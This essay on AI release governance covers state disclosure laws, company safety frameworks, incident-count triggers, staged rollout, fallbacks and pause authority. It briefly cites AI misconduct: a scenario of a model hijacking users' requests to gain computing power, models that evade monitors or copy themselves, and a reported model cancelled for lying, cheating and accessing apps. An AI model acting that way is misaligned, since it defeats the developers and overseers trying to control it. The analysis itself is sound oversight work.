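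**State laws** in America rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. After release, they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that ban away. Illinois has become the third state to pass a law on frontier developers.

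The California and New York laws apply both before and after release, but neither lets an official withdraw a model because it is unsafe. They should shorten detection time, because regulators will hear about incidents sooner. Their effect on reaction time will depend on what the companies do after an incident. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so it could remove these reporting duties unless Congress wrote its own.

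Regulators have also used laws unrelated to frontier AI. In March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal information. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. None of these governments had approved the product first, and all acted within weeks. But these harms were easy to see, and a temporary block on a chatbot has few downsides for a government.

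### What companies promise about released models

Company frameworks matter more because so few officials can order a withdrawal. Most of the frameworks' detailed rules concern the decision to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels and requires stronger safeguards at each one before the company can deploy a model. The chief executive or another senior manager makes the decision on advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. The framework doesn't prevent the board from ordering a withdrawal, but it doesn't name a test result or a number of incidents that would require one. Google DeepMind's framework also centres on a review before launch.

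Anthropic once had a more explicit rule. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to withdraw a model already in use and replace it with a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and Anthropic couldn't supply temporary protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropped some of its firmer commitments to stop, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. These reports give the company repeated occasions to reconsider a release, but they don't commit it to any particular response.

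Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised somewhat more. If they conclude that a model's serious risks are no longer acceptable, they are supposed to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The company makes that judgement itself until the Commission disagrees.

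Jackson objects to leaving such decisions to companies at all. He thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but points out that every developer has a financial reason to keep its best model on the market, and that a competitor may be less careful. His argument is about releases, but it applies more strongly to withdrawals, because a company that withdraws a model loses existing revenue as well as expected revenue and disrupts its customers.

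California's law makes these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. A firm rule on withdrawal in that framework would therefore be legally binding, which makes the rule more credible but also gives the company a reason to keep the wording vague. Developers can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

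## Designing a release gate that keeps reversal cheap

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer can set rules for withdrawing it, when nobody has an approval to defend and no customer depends on the model yet. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early plan for this in *Deployment corrections*, which they adapted from how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They expected pre-release tests to miss some dangers, partly because users find ways to make a model more capable after release, such as by connecting it to other software.

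O'Brien and colleagues' plan includes many steps short of withdrawal. A developer can block certain users, cap the number of requests per hour, switch off a function such as web browsing, or forbid the model's use in high-stakes work. It can also limit access to approved customers. These steps let staff act on weak evidence. They work only while the developer controls access, so the plan excludes open-weight models.

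### Approvals that expire

An expiring approval lets regulators refuse to renew without overturning their original decision, as with Volkswagen's annual emissions certificates.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes close to this for AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most capable models, requires developers to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and at least every six months for their most capable models. But a model's release doesn't lapse if the update is late or unconvincing.

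Six months is also a long time for frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day approval would fit that pace better, though there would still be an average of 45 days between a fault appearing at a random time and the next renewal. Renewal therefore works best for problems that develop slowly, such as users' growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. The approval should also end early if the developer changes what it approved, for instance by giving the model new tools.

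Renewals take up staff time and make customers nervous. A hospital might not build its records system around a model that could lose its approval in three months. One answer is for the developer to stop taking new customers when approval lapses but let existing ones keep the model for a fixed period, an approach the British regulator took with Tavneos.

Renewal became a formality for most European drugs. To prevent this, the developer could make renewal depend on new test results and the model's incident record, so that an application that only repeats the launch documents would fail.

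### Triggers fixed before release

A trigger commits the developer to a response before anyone knows whether the news will be bad. Self-set stopping rules did little in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, so someone outside the launch team should choose the trigger, and the launch team should accept it in writing.

Suppose a developer expects two verified severe incidents a week from a model that is working as intended, and agrees to pause the model if there are six or more in any week. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a week, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. With λ = 2, the chance of six or more is about 1.7%, so the trigger would pause a model that is working as intended nearly once a year on average. If the true rate rises to eight a week, the trigger would fire in about 81%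 of weeks.

| Pause at | False pauses (true rate 2 a week) | Chance of a pause each week if the rate is 4 | Chance of a pause each week if the rate is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 incidents | 5.3% of weeks, or 2.7 a year | 37% | 90% |
| 6 incidents | 1.7% of weeks, or 0.9 a year | 21% | 81% |
| 8 incidents | 0.1% of weeks, or one in about 18 years | 5% | 55% |

All three triggers lead to a pause fairly quickly when the rate jumps to eight. When the rate only doubles, from two to four, the average wait for a pause is 2.7 weeks with a trigger of five, 4.7 weeks with six and almost 20 weeks with eight. During those 20 weeks the model would cause about 39 severe incidents beyond the number the developer had expected.

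Lowering the trigger from six to five adds about 1.9 false pauses a year, but the pause after a doubling comes about two weeks sooner, which prevents about four incidents if the pause stops the extra harm. If the rate doubles once a year, the lower trigger is worthwhile as long as a false pause does less harm than about two severe incidents. Sending users to the previous model for a day would probably do less harm than that. Cutting off every customer for a week might do more, and a developer facing that much disruption will choose a trigger of eight, or ignore the trigger when it fires.

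O'Brien and colleagues suggest several thresholds, with a low one for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. In the example, the developer could cap requests after five incidents and restrict the model to approved customers after eight.

These calculations are less reliable if incidents aren't independent. Suppose people copy each other, so that incidents always come in pairs, with one pair a week on average. The expected number is still two, but six incidents now need only three pairs, and the trigger fires wrongly in 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsettled questions whether a repeat of the same failure should count as a new incident. Growth causes false alarms too. If the number of users doubles, expected incidents double to four, and a trigger set at six incidents fires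 in 21% of weeks even though the model is no more dangerous. Counting incidents per million users avoids this.

A trigger also counts only the incidents that people or monitors detect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest, but 11.0% of the incidents they raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. If monitors miss 38.3% of severe incidents and the trigger counts only what monitors find, a true rate of eight would be recorded as about five. The chance of reaching the threshold of six for a pause would then drop from 81% to 37%.

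Monitors have probably improved since then, but most of Microsoft's incidents were slow or failed services, which are easier to detect automatically than a model giving a teenager dangerous advice. Other companies also hold some of the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how customers build a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of harm. A developer may see little of the data on how people use the products unless its contracts require customers to share it.

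For the worst harms, the trigger should be a single near miss rather than several incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, while California's also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer that used the EU definition for its trigger would leave out such near misses.

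### A trigger based on forecasts

A developer can also act on tests before any incident happens. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In their example, the argument stays open after release:

1. Paid attackers keep trying to defeat the model's safeguards, using the same forums and black markets as criminals.
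2. The developer measures how much time each attacker needs to get harmful requests answered.
3. A mathematical model turns those times into an estimate of yearly harm, based on how long would-be criminals are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed.
4. If the forecast goes above the agreed limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Reacting within a month is quick enough only if the harm takes much longer than that. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which works for any request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because an amateur might need months of work to cause large-scale harm, so a one-month reaction was quick enough. The inputs are illustrative, and they call the one-month figure arbitrary, but a developer could use the same method to work out how quickly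 it would need to react.

This approach needs a permanent team of attackers, and its estimates are highly uncertain. If the developer chooses cautious assumptions throughout, the forecast will keep producing false alarms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly proposes a "living" safety case, with performance indicators and alert thresholds for them. But nobody has settled how much a bad reading should reduce confidence in the whole argument, a problem that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves to future work.

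### A different person decides

A new decision-maker helped in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, so someone other than the person who approved the release should decide whether to reverse it.

The EU code only partly guards against lock-in. It allows a developer to put its head of product in charge of responding to serious incidents, as long as another executive with no role in products or research helps to monitor the risks and a board committee or similar body oversees the process. The developer could instead have the independent executive decide whether to pause the model and the head of product supply evidence of its benefits.

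An outsider takes time to understand the model and, like a separate drug-safety office, may give too little weight to its benefits. The arrangement can also fail without anyone noticing, for instance if the chief executive appoints both people and pays both in company shares. As with drugs, the independent executive should see the incident reports before the launch file.

### The developer keeps the burden of proof

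Once a trigger has fired, the restriction should stay until the developer shows that the model meets the agreed standard again. The burden of proof would then remain on the developer, as it was before release, much as accelerated approval kept it on Pepaxto's manufacturer.

The standard for restoring a paused model has to be achievable. No developer can show that a model has no jailbreaks, so requiring this would make every pause permanent. A developer could instead show that severe incidents occur in fewer than, say, 1 in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, this would take about 300,000 conversations without a severe incident. Because a paused model has no conversations, the developer would first have to return it to a small group of users to collect this evidence.

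This rule is expensive when the alarm is false, because the developer loses revenue while it proves that nothing was wrong. It also fails if the developer can choose its tests after seeing the results, as Oncopeptides tried to do with Pepaxto. The developer should therefore name the tests before release, and outsiders should be able to repeat them. Under the European Commission's code, independent evaluators must get free access to the released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The code also says developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

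### Staged rollout

A staged rollout gives the developer evidence from the first users while the harm is still small. Suppose a model severely harms 1 in 100,000 users each week. A full release to 10 million users would cause about 100 severe incidents a week. A release to 1% of them would cause about one a week, and the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three weeks. By then the small release would have caused about three incidents, while the full release would have caused about 300.

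The method is much weaker for rarer harms. If the model harms 1 in 10 million users a week, the 1% stage would need to last almost six years for the same chance of seeing a case. The delay also withholds the model's benefits from the other 99%, and a competitor may release its own model to everyone in the meantime.

Early users may also be the wrong people to learn from. One possible safeguard listed in the code is to give vetted users access first and then expand gradually, but vetted users are unlikely to include the criminals who will attack the model after general release. Google's staged rollout missed a fault in 2025 for a similar reason. A developer can partly make up for this by paying skilled attackers to join the first group.

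### A fallback that still works

A developer can reverse a release quickly if the previous version is ready to use, as it was for GPT-4o. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests tools that would automatically return a system to a version known to be safe.

A spare model that serves 5% of users doesn't have the computing capacity to take on the other 95% at once, so the developer must either pay for idle chips or accept a slower or smaller service during a reversal. The developer could decide beforehand who gets the limited capacity, starting with customers such as emergency services.

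An old model can also become unsafe while it is kept as a fallback. People may discover new jailbreaks that work on it, and its filters may go out of date. It might also share the new model's fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model hijacks its users' requests to get more computing power, and the developer keeps all earlier models offline until it knows whether they would do the same. The fallback therefore needs to be checked regularly with current safety tests. Customers' software needs testing with it too, since a program written for the new model may send documents that are too long for the old one.

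Even a good fallback won't solve every problem. Rollback fixed 15.2% of the high-severity generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. Engineers handled others with measures such as adding capacity or blocking a single abusive user. On average, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as other incidents.

### Notice and help for users

Much of the disruption from withdrawing a model falls on its users, so helping them switch makes reversal easier. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Few other products depended on either of these early models, so there was little to switch. OpenAI had far more trouble removing GPT-4o, which people had used for over a year.

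A developer planning to retire a model can announce the date months ahead and help customers test the replacement. An emergency leaves no time for that, so the contract has to cover it in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that expressly allow the developer to restrict a model and require customers in safety-critical work to keep a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest exceptions to any guarantee of availability, because a developer that owes compensation for every hour offline will feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Refunds or credits could make customers less hostile to a pause.

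Contracts can't guarantee that the backups work. A customer may promise to keep trained staff ready and then dismiss them once the AI has done the job reliably for a year. Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a reversal. If a developer announces that it will close a security hole on Friday, attackers can exploit it until then.

O'Brien and colleagues also mention a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, which could pay part of a developer's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop careless developers from relying on careful ones to cover their losses.

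### Practising reversals

Practice gives staff a chance to find problems like Knight Capital's failed rollback while the stakes are low. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before release, so that a developer can be confident it can react within the time assumed in its safety case.

Drills also produce measurements. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes exercises built around events such as an attempt to steal a model from inside a company. The organisers would record how long staff take to assess the problem, how long an intruder goes undetected and whether people adopt the fixes. A developer could also test the reversal itself by moving 1% of real users to the previous model for an hour every three months.

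AI companies have promised such exercises, but their public commitments lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic only partial credit for an earlier version of its policy. The company had said it would develop incident procedures, including emergency limits on access, and run exercises to test them. But it didn't describe any existing procedures or how it would share information with outsiders.

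Live drills interrupt some users' work, so companies may prefer tabletop discussions, but these don't show whether the servers can handle the switch. Staff may also perform well simply because they know the date and the scenario. An unannounced drill at night would be less popular but more informative.

### Authority to pause

The original approval should state who may pause the model, so that nobody needs a second approval in an emergency. Otherwise a pause could wait in the kind of approval queue that may slow software teams' repairs.

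This follows the example of the cord Toyota installed along its production lines, which any worker could pull to stop the line. In the scenario of the hijacked requests, the leader of the monitoring team consults the emergency plan at five in the morning and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive or the head of security. Some failures happen too fast even for that, so O'Brien and colleagues would let software automatically block certain outputs, such as instructions for making a new pathogen, because the damage is done once the text reaches the user.

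The more people who can pause a model, the more mistaken pauses there will be. A disgruntled employee or an intruder who takes over an employee's account could also misuse the power. Milder steps do less damage when they are mistaken or misused, so a junior employee might be allowed to cap requests alone but need a second person to shut the model down. Restarting the model should always require a fuller review than pausing it.

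The power to pause a product is of little use if people are afraid to use it. An engineer who stops a product with hundreds of millions of users and turns out to be wrong may reasonably expect to miss the next promotion. The company could promise in advance not to punish pauses made in good faith, but staff will judge that promise by how the company treats the first person who relies on it.

### What reversal can't undo

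None of these measures work on published or stolen weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run without the developer's filters. Cloud companies could help a little. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on a few companies' data centres, and those companies could cut off a customer that uses a dangerous model. But they would be less likely to notice a small group running one copy, and they couldn't stop people who own their hardware.

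Published weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. In another invented scenario, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters of a more capable model, which its developer then has to withdraw. A developer may therefore need to reassess a model because someone else's model has leaked.

Some harm happens before anyone can react. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their one-month deadline wouldn't work for attacks that need only a few requests. If a user has already received a workable design for a pathogen and passed it on, closing the account won't get the design back.

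Other harms develop too gradually to set off an alarm. O'Brien and colleagues are unsure whether restricting a model would help with broad social effects, such as the loss of skills in an important industry. By the time such effects are clear, people may depend on the model more than ever.

Reversing a release can also hurt people. A sudden shutdown might stop a crisis line from sorting its calls, or leave an electricity company without the program that balances its network. The developer then has to compare the harm from the model with the harm from removing it, and may know little about either.

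### How easy reversal could weaken the gate

If developers can easily undo a release, they may be less careful in deciding whether to make it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition will lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too much on correcting them later. In 2023 they found that some companies had delayed models for safety tests, while others had rushed theirs out. Nobody seems to have measured whether a good rollback plan makes a company less careful.

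Faster and less costly reversal could give a developer a logical reason to relax the gate. In the earlier worked example, a safe product was worth 100, and release was worthwhile above a 37.5% chance of safety if reversal took four weeks and cost 20. If reversal instead took one week and cost nothing, the threshold would fall to about 9%. The developer could then justify releasing a product that is very probably unsafe.

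This may be acceptable for minor faults that end when the developer withdraws the release, and software companies release many small changes on that basis. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that an unsafe product does irreversible harm worth 10,000 before anyone can react. That adds 200 to the expected loss.

| | Chance of safety needed: reversal in 4 weeks, cost 20 | Chance of safety needed: reversal in 1 week, no cost |
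|---|---|---|
| All harm stops with reversal | 37.5% | about 9% |
| 2% chance of irreversible harm | about 72% | about 68% |

In the second row, making reversal much faster and cheaper barely lowers the standard, because it does not reduce the largest part of the loss. A rollback plan should therefore count in favour of release only for the harms that rollback would stop.

A company can help keep the gate strict by setting the pass mark before anyone writes the rollback plan. It could also publish the share of its releases that it later reverses. A rising share might mean that the gate has become less strict or that staff have become more willing to admit mistakes, so outsiders would need to look at the individual cases to tell which.

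### Releases that need a strict gate

A strict gate has a fixed standard, and a model that fails it stays unreleased however good the rollback plan is. It makes sense where serious harm could happen faster than the developer can react, or where the developer would lose the ability to react at all:

- **Open weights.** Publication is permanent, so it should be a separate decision from offering the model as a service. The European Commission's code suggests holding the weights back at first, which gives the developer time to collect evidence while it can still reverse the release.
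- **Models that could help an amateur to kill many people**, for example with a biological weapon. One success is enough, and nobody can recall the instructions.
- **Models that can attack well-defended computer systems on their own**, copy themselves or evade their monitors. The gate for these has to come before the company's own staff use the model, because a model can do damage or escape from inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that could block internal use, and it encrypted the stored copies of the model.
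- **Models for services that can't safely lose them**, such as hospitals and power networks, until the operator has shown in a drill that its backup works.

A more independent model also needs a stricter gate, since a model that works for hours unsupervised can do more before anyone checks it. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was a candidate of this kind. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), observers had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

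Many other releases can pass through a lighter gate. An update to a chatbot's tone, for instance, adds no dangerous ability, runs on the developer's own servers and leaves the previous version available. The developer can test it briefly, give it to a few users and restore the previous version if they report problems. Someone outside the launch team should decide which gate applies, because the team will usually have a deadline and a reason to call its model an ordinary update.
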